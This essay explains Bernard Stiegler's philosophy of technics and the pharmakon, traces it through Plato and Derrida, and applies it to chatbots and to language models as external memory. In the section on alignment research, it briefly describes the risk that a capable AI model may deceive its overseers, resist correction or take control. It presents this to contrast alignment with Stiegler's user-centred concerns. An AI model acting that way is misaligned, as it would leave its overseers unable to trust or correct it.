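# Bernard Stiegler's Pharmacology of Technics and Artificial Intelligence

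## Who Stiegler was and what he meant by technics

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher of technology. He argued that human beings have never existed apart from the things they make, and that tools, writing and machines helped form human thought. He used the word "technics" for all human making and its products, from flint tools to software. He believed that because people depend so deeply on technics, every technique can poison them as well as heal them. He called this double character pharmakon, the Greek word for a drug. Stiegler died two years before ChatGPT was released, but other philosophers have since applied his ideas to chatbots. Their account of AI's dangers is quite different from the one most AI safety researchers use.

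### From prison to the Centre Pompidou

Stiegler came to philosophy late. He was a communist at sixteen, dropped out of school around May 1968, and raised goats until drought forced him to stop. He then opened a jazz club in a former brothel, where the philosopher Gérard Granel was a regular. *Bernard Stiegler, 1952-2020*, an obituary in Radical Philosophy, reports that the police drove the club out of business after he refused to inform on local mobsters, and that he then turned to robbing banks and went to prison for five years after the fourth robbery.

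Stiegler got a cell of his own by going on hunger strike. There he read in silence, mainly Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, whose method begins by suspending everyday beliefs about the world to examine experience itself. Imprisonment had already suspended those beliefs for Stiegler. He later recalled that losing the outside world also left him empty inside, so he had to rebuild both a world and a self from nothing. But Kurt Lampe, who has written on Stiegler's debt to the Stoic Epictetus, also quotes him as saying that in the cell one is "much more free". Stiegler kept the story out of public view until a talk in 2003, long after his main ideas were in print. With that history known, his whole philosophy could be read as a generalisation from those years, when he kept his mind going with books and daily exercises.

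From a distance, Granel supervised Stiegler's first thesis, on Plato and Marx as thinkers of technology. He then steered Stiegler to Jacques Derrida, the philosopher best known for arguing that writing is more than a copy of speech. Stiegler submitted his doctorate under Derrida in 1993 and published it in French a year later. The English translation, *Technics and Time, 1: The Fault of Epimetheus*, appeared in 1998. Two more volumes followed in French, in 1996 and 2001, and he promised others that never came out.

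He spent much of the rest of his career running organisations. He directed the national audiovisual institute and IRCAM, the music research centre associated with Pierre Boulez. In 2005 he co-founded Ars Industrialis, part think-tank and part lobby group, which campaigned for an industry that would build digital tools to strengthen people's minds. It had over 40,000 members at its peak. In 2006 he set up the Institut de recherche et d'innovation at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, where his colleagues built software for annotating films and texts. He wrote quickly, in dense prose full of words he had coined, and some readers took him for an alarmist or a Luddite. The Radical Philosophy obituary calls the Luddite charge unfair to someone who put so much work into building alternatives, and his record at the Pompidou supports this.

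### The fault of Epimetheus

Stiegler opens his first book by complaining that philosophers have refused to think about technics. He argues that the Greeks separated knowledge (*epistēmē*) from skill (*tekhnē*) early on, and gave skill the lower status. The occasion was political, because philosophers were accusing the Sophists, who taught public speaking for pay, of turning language into an instrument of power. Aristotle then supported this ranking with a theory that living things have the source of their growth and movement inside them, while manufactured things do not. On that view, an axe is only a means to somebody's end and has no development of its own, so a philosopher can understand it by understanding what its user wants.

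Stiegler finds an older view in the myth of Prometheus and Epimetheus, as Plato has the Sophist Protagoras tell it. After shaping the mortal creatures from earth and fire, the gods charge the two Titan brothers with equipping them. Epimetheus begs to do this alone. He balances the animals' abilities so that no species will die out, giving some strength without speed, weaker ones speed, and small ones wings or a home underground. When he reaches the humans, he has nothing left. Prometheus finds them naked and unarmed on the day they must come up into the light, so he steals skill in the arts from Hephaestus and Athena, along with the fire needed to use it.

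Stiegler reads the myth as an account of what kind of being a human is. Animals received their qualities as a gift, while humans received something to make up for a lack. He calls this a prosthesis, in the literal Greek sense of a thing placed in front. A prosthesis ordinarily replaces a lost limb, but the humans in the myth have lost nothing, because there never was a complete human who got by without tools. Stiegler therefore rejects any story of a natural state followed by a fall. Humans enter the myth only through two faults, a forgetting and a theft, and he speaks of a *défaut d'origine*, a lack where one would expect an origin. The media theorist Mark B. N. Hansen concludes from this that people become human contingently, by being coupled with technics, and have no underlying essence.

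Prometheus's name stands for foresight, and his brother Epimetheus's for hindsight, the wisdom of someone who learns from his mistakes. Humans take after both, since they plan ahead with their tools and find out late what the tools have done.

Stiegler argues that the story of Prometheus makes no sense without his brother Epimetheus, whom the familiar reading leaves out. That reading treats the story as a warning against overreach, which is why Mary Shelley could subtitle *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus". A human being, already complete, greedily seizes a power that belongs to the gods and suffers for it, and the lesson is restraint. Stiegler connects this suspicion of technics with the philosophical tradition he is attacking, in which *tekhnē* is where humans do violence to nature and take themselves for gods. Once Epimetheus is included, the theft becomes a rescue, and humans can't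 show restraint by giving the fire back, because they would not exist without it.

Stiegler follows the classicist Jean-Pierre Vernant, who showed that in Hesiod's older versions of the myth the Promethean gifts turn against the people who receive them. Fire is useful in the hearth but destructive when it spreads. Humans also have no built-in nature that determines how they should live, so they must decide this among themselves through politics. In Protagoras's version, they still lack that art when they receive fire. Stiegler adds that humans must produce their own qualities, and that nothing guarantees these qualities will become theirs, since they "may rather become those of technics". A society could build its skill and memory into machines and keep little of either. Stiegler's remark about human qualities dates from 1994 and is close to his later complaint about computers.

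A myth is not proof, and this one is exaggerated, since humans do have large brains, deft hands and a capacity for speech. Stiegler needs a reason to think that these traits did not come first and then lead to tools, and he looks for it in prehistory.

### Tools as memory outside the body

His main authority here is André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986), a French prehistorian who described human evolution as a process of exteriorisation, in which functions that belong to the body in other animals pass into objects outside it. A blade, for example, does the work of claws. *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, a short text by Stiegler on the Ars Industrialis website, relies on a 1959 find in the Olduvai gorge in Tanzania, where a skeleton about 1.75 million years old lay together with stone tools. The creature weighed some thirty kilos and walked upright, which left its hands free. Toolmaking was therefore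 under way long before anything like the modern brain existed. Brain and tools then changed together until the Neanderthals, after whom the brain hardly changed while tools went from flint to the computer. Stiegler concludes that most human evolution now takes place outside the body.

Stiegler's account of technics is a theory of memory because it explains how experience is handed down. Living things in general have two kinds of memory. One is genetic and belongs to the species. The other is in the nervous system and holds what an individual has learned, and it dies with the individual. A worked flint adds a third kind, because its shape preserves its maker's gestures, and somebody who picks it up after the maker's death can learn from it how to make another. Stiegler calls this technical memory epiphylogenetic, a coinage that joins individual experience (*epi*) to the descent of the species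 (*phylogenesis*). His everyday example is a lost mobile phone. The owner loses the numbers of friends and colleagues, and discovers that this part of their memory had long been in the phone and not in their head.

In his last years Stiegler preferred the word exosomatisation. *Psychopolitical Anaphylaxis* (Ross, 2021) traces it to the mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka, who wrote in 1945 of "exosomatic evolution", the growth of organs outside the body. Stiegler argued that the organism cannot survive without these external organs.

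Stiegler goes further than Leroi-Gourhan, who reserved true symbolic thought for a later stage when the brain was ready. Stiegler argues that tools and the mind emerged together, and that we can never settle whether the cortex made flint tools possible or the tools made the cortex possible. He hypothesises that once tools stood between our ancestors and their surroundings, they changed which brain mutations were advantageous. This doesn't require acquired traits to be inherited, and biologists take seriously the idea that a species' own products change the selection it undergoes. But the question of which came first may still have an answer. Skeletons found beside tools can't provide it, and Stiegler tends to treat that gap in the evidence as a philosophical result. His argument about present technology requires only that every child now grows up among artefacts and acquires a mind by learning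 to use them, which is hard to dispute.

Derrida had a different doubt. According to Radical Philosophy, he was not persuaded that a driver "reads" and "writes" a car, or a musician an instrument, as an author does a book. This is a fair worry, since an axe records very little compared with a page of Plato. Stiegler concedes most of the point in his text for Ars Industrialis. People made flints to cut meat, and the flints carried memory only as a side effect, whereas writing and its successors exist to carry it. So tools hold memory to very different degrees, and his theory applies most strongly to those designed to hold it.

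### How persons and groups take shape

Memory outside the body also explains why *Technics and Time* has "time" in its title. In *Being and Time*, Martin Heidegger had described human existence as stretched between an inherited past, which nobody alive has lived through, and a future that each person anticipates, ending in death. Stiegler's translator Daniel Ross (2020) explains in *A Summary of Bernard Stiegler, Technics and Time, 1* that Heidegger considered what artefacts contribute to this sense of history but denied that they could give access to time's true character. Stiegler thought that only artefacts could, because a past older than one's own birth can reach a person only through ruins, books, tools and recordings. Ross similarly states the book's thesis as the claim that technics is the horizon of human existence.

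Here Stiegler draws on Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), a French philosopher who thought we should explain individuals by the process that produces them, which he called individuation. A person's individuation never finishes, and it happens only within a group that is itself still taking shape, so the "I" and the "we" form each other. Bluemink (2021), in *On Psychic and Collective Individuation*, gives the example of people who say "we won the war" about a war that ended before they were born. By adopting a past they never lived, they become members of a nation, which lasts only as long as people keep adopting its past.

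Simondon gave technical objects a minor part in this, as Bluemink notes. Stiegler makes them central, because the speaker who says we "won" the war knows it from schoolbooks, films and memorials. In a passage in the P2P Foundation's *Techno-Logical Individuation*, he says that a shared stock of such memory devices links the I and the we. If the devices change, then both the persons and the groups will change. Technical systems also develop by a logic of their own, and in Ars Industrialis' *Nanomutations, hypomnemata and grammatisation* he says they periodically disrupt the formation of persons and societies.

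Stiegler saw the relationship between people and their tools as a spiral. People invent a tool, the tool changes how they remember, pay attention and desire, and the changed people then reinvent the tool. The spiral continues only while users learn enough from their tools to remake them, and he came to think that users of consumer technology mostly do not learn enough to do so.

### What alignment researchers mean by AI risk

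Researchers in AI alignment start with the AI system itself and try to make it pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a large model instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They repeatedly adjust it so that its outputs score better on a measure that only approximates what they want. The trained model can do well on that measure while aiming at something else, and the difference may not show until people use it in conditions unlike its training. These researchers use "AI risk" chiefly to mean the harm to be expected when such a system is also very capable. It might deceive the people who oversee it, resist correction, and in the worst case take control away from them. Proposed remedies include better training, tests for hidden aims, methods for inspecting how a model works internally, and limits on what it may do unsupervised.

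This picture takes people and their purposes as given, and the question is whether the machine will serve them. Stiegler's argument gives a reason to doubt that starting point, because tools help form their users' purposes. He would look for damage in the users, and could expect to find some even where the machine did as it was told. Both concerns can be justified at once, since a system that escapes its overseers may also have caused its users to lose their skills. Tests of the machine can provide evidence about the first concern, but the second calls for studies of the people who rely on it.

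The evidence and much of the argument about present-day AI come from Stiegler's successors. Anne Alombert, a philosopher at the University of Paris 8, has applied his critique to generative AI. Yuk Hui, one of Stiegler's doctoral students, argues that there is no single universal technics and that different cultures could develop technology in different ways. Daniel Ross, who edited and translated Stiegler's *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019* (2020), continues Stiegler's late work on exosomatisation and entropy in his own books.

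## Why every technique is both remedy and poison

Stiegler had the idea before he chose the word *pharmakon* for it. As head of IRCAM in the early 2000s, he wanted musicians, engineers and biologists to be able to discuss instruments together, and he called his method general organology. He used it to trace how changes in the organs of the living body, artificial organs such as tools and machines, and social organisations affect one another. In an interview from the last year of his life, printed in *Bernard Stiegler* (Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, 2024), he explains that *pharmakon* later struck him as a clearer name for what he was after. The Greek word means remedy or poison depending on the context (Wark and Soncul, 2023, *A Media-Theoretical Armamentarium*). It is famous from Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, on which Derrida had written a long essay.

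### Theuth's gift and Thamus's reply

Near the end of the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the origin of writing. The Egyptian god Theuth brings his inventions to King Thamus and urges him to share them with the people. Thamus praises some and criticizes others. Theuth calls writing "an elixir of memory and wisdom", in the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, where "elixir" translates the Greek word *pharmakon*.

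Thamus replies that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention because he loves it as a father loves his child. He expects writing to make people forgetful, the opposite of what Theuth promises, because those who trust external marks will stop exercising their own memory. Theuth has found a drug for being reminded, not for remembering. His pupils will also read many things "without instruction", so they will seem to know a lot while remaining mostly ignorant, and they will be hard to get on with.

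Socrates then adds his own complaint that a text is like a painting, which looks alive but stays silent when questioned. He also objects that a text reaches people who have no business with it as well as those who understand it, and that it can't defend itself against a bad reader. According to an editor's note to one English edition of Plato's *Phaedrus*, the reasoning behind this is that knowledge exists only in a mind, because only a mind can keep reinterpreting what it knows in answer to each new challenge.

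Plato wrote all this down, so he probably did not want people simply to stop writing. Earlier in the *Phaedrus*, Socrates grants that writing is not shameful unless it is done badly. He also allows that a wise man may write to store up reminders for his old age and for others who follow the same path. Written words help a reader who already knows the subject, so the harm depends on what the reader has learned by other means.

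### Derrida on a word that cannot be settled

In "Plato's Pharmacy", an essay in *Dissemination*, Derrida discusses French translations in which Theuth offers the king a "remedy". He doesn't call this wrong, since Theuth is promoting his invention and wants the king to hear only the good sense of the word. But readers who see only "remedy" miss that Thamus is turning Theuth's own word against him.

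Derrida argues that a *pharmakon* "can never be simply beneficial", and he finds two reasons in Plato's other dialogues. In the *Protagoras*, Plato counts drugs among the things that are both good and painful. In the *Timaeus*, he compares a disease to a living creature with its own natural course, warns that a doctor who interrupts it with drugs will usually make it worse, and recommends exercise and regimen instead. On this view, drugs do harm because they are artificial and come from outside. Thamus likewise objects to writing because letters do from outside what memory should do from within.

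Derrida's real target is this division between inside and outside. Plato puts living memory, truth and goodness on one side and dead marks on the other. Derrida doubts that anyone could draw that line without already relying on something like writing. Socrates' own wording supports this doubt, since he describes the best kind of speech as a word "written with intelligence in the mind of the learner". If even good memory is a kind of inscription, Plato can't exclude writing as something foreign to it. Derrida concludes that writing has no essence or value of its own, positive or negative, and that translating *pharmakon* as only cure or only poison destroys the word's double meaning in the text. He also denies that Plato simply condemned writing. Tampoia's *Bi-medial Plato, Derrida’s pharmakon* quotes his remark that only a "blind or grossly insensitive reading" could suggest this. Derrida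 thinks Plato was mainly attacking the Sophists, such as Hippias, who boasted of his memory technique and his other skills.

### Stiegler's complaint, and positive pharmacology

Stiegler agreed with Derrida that there is no pure inside, but he told Heidenreich and Weber-Stein that "With Derrida you don't have any positive discourse on the pharmakon". For Stiegler, the decisive question was how to turn a poison into a remedy. He had made the same point in an academic article, *Pharmacologie et prolétarisation* (2014). Grammatology, Derrida's study of writing, could never become a positive science, but Stiegler thought it could become a positive practice, which he called pharmacology. In a passage that e-flux published, he adds that pharmacology prepares a therapeutics, meaning the way a society adopts a whole system of techniques over time. The constructive half of this work, which he calls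 "positive pharmacology", is the search for the conditions under which a harmful technique becomes beneficial.

Some of Derrida's readers dislike the move. The artist Chatonsky writes in *Les deux pharmakon / The Two Pharmakon* that he long read Stiegler as continuing Derrida's work, then began to notice something that looked like a betrayal. Stiegler does change the subject, from a word in a text to what writing does to people. No further research will tell us whether Theuth's *pharmakon* "really" means cure, but we can at least try to find out how writing affects people. Even the quarrel between Theuth and Thamus is partly about a factual question, whether writing will make the Egyptians remember less. Stiegler was right not to extend Derrida's undecidability from the word *pharmakon* to writing itself.

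Stiegler called a good relation to a technique adoption and a bad one adaptation. Someone with experience can adopt morphine as a painkiller, for a short time and at the right rate, while someone without that experience merely adapts to the drug and may become addicted. He also liked the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's example of a small child who is in a sense addicted to its teddy bear, and needs to be. A good enough mother can tell when the attachment has stopped helping and the child should leave the bear behind. She has *savoir*, a French word that Stiegler preferred to "knowledge" because it includes know-how and experience as well as theory.

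One can use Stiegler's general organology to diagnose a technique by asking which human capacity it takes over, whether the people who use it can take that capacity back, and which institutions teach them how. Stiegler himself left no such checklist.

With writing, the capacity is remembering long stretches of language exactly. Before writing, a poem lasted only as long as somebody could recite it. Readers can regain this capacity, because anyone who learns letters can use them and most people who learn to read also learn to write. They can copy a text, argue with it and write a reply. But this takes years of guided practice, and the pupils Thamus describes read "without instruction".

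Schools provide the instruction. In the interview, Stiegler agrees with Michel Foucault that schools drill children into discipline, but he says they also pass knowledge from one generation to the next, so he calls the school "a system of care". A school can teach everyone to read and still fail to provide this care. Stiegler disliked European education's turn towards measurable skills after the international PISA tests began in 2000. He thought a skill is always standardised, whereas knowledge lets a person give a new answer in a new situation. A pupil who can only decode a page and repeat it resembles the one Thamus described.

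We can't tell whether Thamus was right, because nobody measured the memories of Greeks before and after the alphabet. People in literate societies probably recite less than they used to, and Stiegler's interviewers recall a generation of grandparents who knew dozens or even hundreds of poems by heart. Defenders of AI often cite Plato to show that such fears are silly, since writing turned out fine. But according to an essay in electronic book review, there is no definite way to tell whether technology has improved our memory and thinking, and a misplaced worry about one invention wouldn't make a worry about another misplaced. If writing did turn out well, it did so together with more than two thousand years of teachers, schools and commentaries. That doesn't show that AI will turn out badly, but it makes the precedent one of writing combined with schooling.

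### Neutral tools, dual use, and costs against benefits

Stiegler rejected the common view that tools are neutral and only their use is good or bad, although he told his interviewers that no *pharmakon* is bad in itself, not even the atomic bomb. The neutral view assumes that a person with settled purposes uses a tool and puts it down unchanged. Stiegler used "tool" for an object and *pharmakon* for a relationship. A mason who has worked with a hammer for years has a different body and a different feel for stone because of it. If tools were neutral, good use would also be safe, but Thamus's pupils forget even though they use writing exactly as its inventor meant it and with no bad intentions.

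A *pharmakon* helps and harms the same person in the same act. A pupil who looks up an answer gets it but misses the exercise of recalling it, and controlling who may own books would not separate these effects. This differs from "dual-use", an arms-control term for goods and knowledge that serve both peaceful and violent ends. Ammonium nitrate, for example, makes both fertiliser and explosives, but the farmer and the bomber are usually different people doing different things, so a government can try to help one and stop the other with licences and inspections.

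Stiegler's approach differs less clearly from cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a ministry deciding whether to give every child a tablet adds up the gains and losses, and buys the tablets if the gains are larger. Stiegler would object that this method assumes people know what they value, although growing up with tablets will change what they value. He also thought that important decisions always need a judgement that nobody can calculate. Still, a careful analyst could count lost skills as a cost and allow for changing tastes. Stiegler could still object that the balance isn't fixed on the day of purchase. Two countries could buy the same tablets and get opposite results because only one trained its teachers. Cost-benefit analysis also sometimes ends in a plain "no", a virtue that talk of remedy and poison can obscure. Stiegler did allow for this, because he thought an expert's knowledge of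 a *pharmakon* includes being able to tell people not to use it.

### Is it the dose?

Stiegler treats techniques as drugs, which people can use too much, too little, or at the wrong moment. His interviewers thought the substance itself must matter too. They compared caffeine with heroin, and the mass use of khat in Somalia with chamber music in nineteenth-century Austria. Stiegler disagreed. He answered that bebop would not have been possible without heroin, and held that there can be no "ontology" of *pharmaka*, meaning no classification of them by what they are in themselves.

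Heroin and caffeine differ in more than their circumstances, because chemistry does much to determine how quickly people become dependent and how much will kill them. Great music by some heroin users doesn't show otherwise. Techniques also differ in themselves. A printed novel ends, while a social media feed keeps loading, no matter who is reading. Stiegler could have admitted this without losing much, since he needed only the weaker claim that social arrangements also make a large difference.

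Writing is a good example. Well into the twentieth century, parents told their children not to lose themselves in books, which is advice about how much to read. But reading less doesn't much help a pupil who reads without understanding, because he needs a teacher. The amount of use may matter more with smartphones, though even there it isn't simply up to the individual. Stiegler worked with poor families north of Paris in which, he said, the parents, the children and even the babies were intoxicated with smartphones, so the children had nobody at home to learn restraint from. His interviewers mention internet executives in Palo Alto who send their own children to Steiner schools to protect them. Stiegler accepted that the relevant skills are unequally spread, but he didn't think class explained everything, because wealthy friends of his couldn't put their phones down either.

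Stiegler put more weight on speed. Alcohol took centuries to spread through the Americas, whereas a new app can be out of date within months. "Adoption takes time", he said, and speed pushes people towards mere adaptation. Speed connects dose with social organisation because a society can absorb a lot of a new technique if its schools and families have time to learn about it first.

Heidenreich and Weber-Stein (2022), in *The Politics of Digital Pharmacology*, distinguish a "liberal" way of doing this from a "republican" one. They explain in the interview that the liberal way leaves each person to work out what is good for them, while the republican way has citizens decide together. Stiegler thought digital pharmacology was unrealistic for individuals, but he also doubted that the nation was the right level and preferred local groups. Kemper (2023), in *The Environment and Frictionless Technology*,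 gives another reason why personal moderation can't be enough. Smooth, effortless devices depend on destructive extraction and infrastructure that their users never see, and because the harm falls on strangers, users can't judge how much use is right.

### Plato's three dangers and generative AI

In her 2025 essay *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert applies these ideas to chatbots. She concludes from Plato, Derrida and Stiegler that there is no pure "augmentation", because whatever extends a human power also diminishes one. She finds three dangers in Plato's account of writing (loss of memory, a sterile culture and manipulation by Sophists) and argues that generative AI revives all three.

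People now delegate self-expression as well as memory when they ask ChatGPT to write a text. Self-expression requires both memory and imagination, since a writer has to picture a reader. Alombert fears that people who stop expressing themselves will lose the ability to do so, as Plato feared that the Greeks would lose the ability to remember.

Her argument about culture starts from how language models work. They calculate likely sequences of words from vast amounts of past text, so rare and original expressions count for little. New ideas usually begin as departures from the norm, so a culture that writes by machine will have fewer of them. As generated text fills the internet and becomes training data for later models, she expects culture to become still more uniform.

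She thinks manipulation is the danger that has grown most. The Sophists recited persuasive speeches that they had neither written nor understood. Chatbots produce fluent text without checking or deliberation, and disinformation businesses can mass-produce it and spread it through fake accounts, helped by recommendation algorithms that favour shocking material.

Only the loss of memory is plainly in Thamus's speech. Derrida brought in the Sophists, and Alombert has to infer the sterile culture from the idea that people can reinterpret and change only what they have recalled for themselves. She also leaves out the complaint that writing cannot answer questions, which fits chatbots worst because they do answer. Some of her technical claims are too strong as well. Developers train their models further after training them to predict text, and many chatbots can now search for sources or run a calculation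 before they answer, so it isn't generally true that no checking takes place.

Alombert attributes these harms to the near-monopolies that develop digital writing for automation and data collection, not to digital writing itself. Her counterexample is Wikipedia. It also runs on software, but people write the articles, argue over them under public rules and correct each other.

### Does "both good and bad" mean anything?

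A sceptic will say that the claim that every technique is both remedy and poison cannot be refuted, since a chatbot counts as a remedy if pupils learn more with it and a poison if they learn less. Stiegler's own remarks lend support to this objection. He told his interviewers that everything can be a *pharmakon*, including a spouse or the theories of Marx. He also said that no general framework will provide ready-made answers, and that one can never prove what really helps. Even *Revisiting the Pharmakon* (2022), which credits him with bringing the concept to the height of its usefulness, describes the thought at its centre as a "simple idea".

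His defenders should concede that the general thesis predicts nothing. Likewise, "every drug has side effects" predicts nothing about aspirin, though it is a good reason to run trials before selling a new drug. Predictions have to come from diagnosing a particular technique. The essay in electronic book review contains a usable one. Following Stiegler, it holds that recording and automation always take some knowledge from people, and that this is simply a loss unless they put the time and energy they save into new knowledge.

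Researchers could test a claim like that by giving one group of pupils a tool together with teaching and practice in whatever the tool does for them, a second group only the tool, and a third group no tool. Some months later they would take the tool away and test all the pupils. Stiegler's account implies that the group given only the tool will have fallen behind the pupils who never had it, but that the taught group will not have. He was wrong about the loss if neither group has fallen behind, and wrong that teaching turns the poison into a remedy if both have. The result could also help decide between his view and the view that tools are neutral, which implies no loss among pupils who used the tool honestly.

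This defence works only if somebody says in advance which capacity will be damaged and over what time span. Otherwise, when the pupils turn out to remember well, a follower of Stiegler can say that the damage was to their attention, or that it will show up in their children. Stiegler rarely committed himself to such specifics, and his refusal to rank techniques by danger made it harder to do so. Toxicologists can make predictions because they rank substances by the organ affected, the dose and the time. Alombert's three dangers are an improvement because they are specific enough to be proved wrong. They would be wrong if people who write with chatbots could express themselves just as well without them, if their texts were no more alike than before, and if their readers were no easier to fool.

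## Memory outside the mind, from writing to language models

King Thamus assumed that memory belongs inside people and that writing, which is outside them, can at best remind them of things. Stiegler thought that writing also changes what people notice when they listen, look or read. To argue this, he returned to how Edmund Husserl, whom he had studied in prison, described hearing a melody.

### Hearing a melody

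Someone who heard only the present instant would hear one note and then another, not a melody. Husserl concluded that the note just past stays in awareness, as just past, while the next one sounds, and this is primary retention. The listener also expects something to follow. Husserl called this expectation protention, and it is easiest to notice when it fails, as when a pianist stops one note before the end.

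Remembering last night's concert is a different act, called secondary retention. The essay *What Retention Is and Is Not* gives several reasons to distinguish the two. The listener is in some sense still hearing the retained note, whereas a recalled note is absent. Some patients with impaired memory are plainly still conscious. Recall also needs retention, because someone replaying a tune in their head has to retain each remembered note as the next one comes.

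Stiegler accepted the distinction but thought the two kinds of memory work together more closely than Husserl had allowed. Nobody retains everything, and in his Nanjing lectures Stiegler says that older memories determine which parts of a sound or a speech a listener keeps. He told his students that each of them was hearing a different lecture, because each brought different memories to the same words and so kept different parts of them.

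He then added a third kind, tertiary retention, which is memory held in an object such as a text, a recording or a database. The lectures summarize the whole account in a formula, A = R3 (R/P), whose letters do not stand for quantities. Attention (A) is an arrangement of retentions (R) and protentions (P), and tertiary retentions (R3) affect how a person arranges them.

### One record, two hearings

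His evidence for the claim is the phonograph. Stiegler (2014), in *Organology of Dreams and Archi-Cinema*, dates a new experience of music to 1877, the year Thomas Edison invented the phonograph. Until then nobody could hear exactly the same performance twice, so if a song struck a listener differently on the second night, the singer might have sung it differently. A record plays the same sound each time, yet the second hearing still differs from the first, so the difference must come from the listener. If she followed the tune the first time, she may now notice the bass, or hear the opening bars as leading to a chorus she already knows. Her memory of the first hearing gives her new expectations and new grounds for picking things out.

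Sometimes a listener who replays a record hears only what she expects, and a little less each time, until the song no longer interests her. At other times she keeps hearing something new in it. Stiegler attributes the first outcome to stereotypes, expectations that have hardened into habit, and the second to "traumatypes", buried expectations that a work can stir up.

Stiegler's argument shows less than he wanted. The memory that selects what the listener notices is her own, so the phonograph may only have revealed something that was always true of listeners. The two hearings may also have differed because she was tired the first time. To show that the record itself shapes what she notices, Stiegler needs one more step, which isn't hard to supply. A jazz student can replay four bars of a solo fifty times, until she hears every note, and she will use that skill at the next live concert. She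 could hardly have acquired it without recordings.

Readers had been returning to unchanged texts for thousands of years before the phonograph was invented in 1877. Stiegler observes that even his own notes read differently to him a week later, though the words are the same. The phonograph extended exact repetition to sound, including the qualities of a voice that spelling leaves out.

### Cutting a flow into pieces

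Stiegler uses the term grammatisation for the process of turning fleeting speech and movement into a lasting form that an object can hold. He took the word from Sylvain Auroux, a historian of the language sciences, who used it to describe how alphabetic writing appeared. The alphabet breaks the nearly continuous stream of speech into a couple of dozen letters that anyone can store, copy and recombine. Stiegler stresses that the result is exact enough for a reader centuries later to recover a thinker's words in order, and with them every step of the reasoning. Following Husserl's late essay "The Origin of Geometry", he argues that this exactness made Greek geometry possible, because a geometer can check a proof only if no step is missing.

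Stiegler was less sure about other scripts. He admitted to his Chinese audience that their characters were a mystery to him because he couldn't read them, but he suggested that the characters had favoured algebra over geometry. He quoted the eighteenth-century sinologist Nicolas Fréret, who compared them to algebraic signs that people understand alike whatever language they speak. This is weak support because Fréret was wrong about how the characters work; most of them contain a hint about pronunciation. The *Zhou Bi*, an early Chinese text on astronomy and mathematics, also demonstrates Pythagoras' theorem with a diagram, although historians disagree about whether that amounts to a proof. Scripts may well influence what people can think, but Stiegler had not shown that Chinese characters did so.

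Stiegler extended grammatisation far beyond language. His broad definition covers any process that records the flow of mental life, divides it up, lays it out in space and makes it reproducible, and he traced its beginning to the cave paintings of about thirty thousand years ago. Industrial machines did the same to gestures. On the Jacquard loom of 1804, rows of holes in punched cards replaced the movements a weaver's assistant had made to raise the threads. Photography and phonography later did this for perception. Computers then did it for analytical thinking, and his examples in Nanjing were big data and AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a Go champion.

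"Dividing up" describes some of these better than others. The groove of a phonograph record is a continuous line with no separate units. The term fits digital audio much better, because it is made by measuring the sound wave tens of thousands of times a second. It also fits the data that companies collect on behaviour. A user experiences an evening of idle browsing as a continuous flow, but the platform stores it as a list of timestamped clicks and pauses.

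### From a web page to a new sentence

Language models take the process further. Suppose somebody writes on a cookery blog, "My grandmother salted the beans only once they were soft." The sentence is a plain example of tertiary retention because it preserves something one person saw in a kitchen. A developer's software copies the page, strips out the menus and adverts, and often drops the author's name and the date. Another program, a tokeniser, splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each with a number. So the sentence goes through grammatisation twice, first into letters, which children learn at school, and then into tokens, which hardly anybody reads.

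Training comes next. Given the words "My grandmother salted the beans only once they were", the model calculates a probability for every token on the list. Say it gives "soft" a probability of 0.02. The training program scores the error as the negative logarithm of that number, −ln 0.02, which is about 3.9. If the model had given "soft" a probability of one half, the error would have been only 0.7. The program then works out how the error would change if each of the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, were slightly different. It nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error:

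new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

L is the error, w is the weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Next time, "soft" might get 0.021. In practice, the program averages these adjustments over many passages at once and repeats the procedure across trillions of tokens. The blogger's sentence affects the weights, but no weight is reserved for that sentence alone.

After the developers have trained the model further to answer questions, a user asks it when to salt beans. The model calculates probabilities for the first token of a reply, a program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again from the longer text. The reply may advise waiting until the beans are soft, in words that nobody has written before. If the user asked for a homely tone, the reply may attribute the advice to an invented grandmother, beginning with "My grandmother always said".

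### Is the model a tertiary retention?

There is a good case that a language model is a form of memory in Stiegler's sense. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's memory as a persistent state, written during training or use, that later affects its outputs in systematic ways. That comes close to Stiegler's idea of experience stored in an object and used again. Some of his readers have already extended the idea to statistics. Metacosmics' *Modeling Memory in the Anthropocene* presents two computed maps, one of the words that tend to occur near "memory" in a sample of memory studies, the other of those near "retention" in writings by Stiegler and his collaborators. It treats such maps as memory work because they organise and pass on what people have written. A language model also stores which words go with which, in far finer detail, so it would be odd to accept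 the maps as memory work but not the model.

The weights may even preserve something of how people remember. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) compares people's recall of lists with the performance of GPT-J, an early open model, on lists of twenty facts, and reports qualitatively similar patterns. Models of this type have no separate memory component, and the paper argues that the similarity comes from the statistics of the training text. If so, people who wrote for human readers left traces in their prose of how human memory works.

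A model's weights can count as memory outside the mind even though nobody can read them, since nobody can read the groove of a record either. Stiegler describes a text as a spatial object that a reader turns back into time, and notes that a record needs a turntable for this and a film needs a projector. A model likewise needs a computer. But while a turntable plays back the music that somebody recorded, a model mostly produces text that nobody put in. Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and *The First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization (L2M2)* (2025) brought together researchers who study this. Users can't rely on it, however, so models lack the exactness that Stiegler valued in the alphabet.

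The weights are also less stable than a page. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) reports that models take in new information remarkably well, and that even small models are probably far better than people at recognising what they have seen. Retaining the information was harder. Training on new text changes the same weights that store the old text, whereas adding a book to a library leaves the other books unchanged.

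Language models also lose most information about authorship. Good Internet's *On Interpolatable Archives* quotes a comparison by Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf between a perfect language model and the infinite library in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, where the books "bear no names" and nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false. A reader who doubts the blog can look up who wrote it, but asking the chatbot for a source lets the reader check only that source, not the model's memory.

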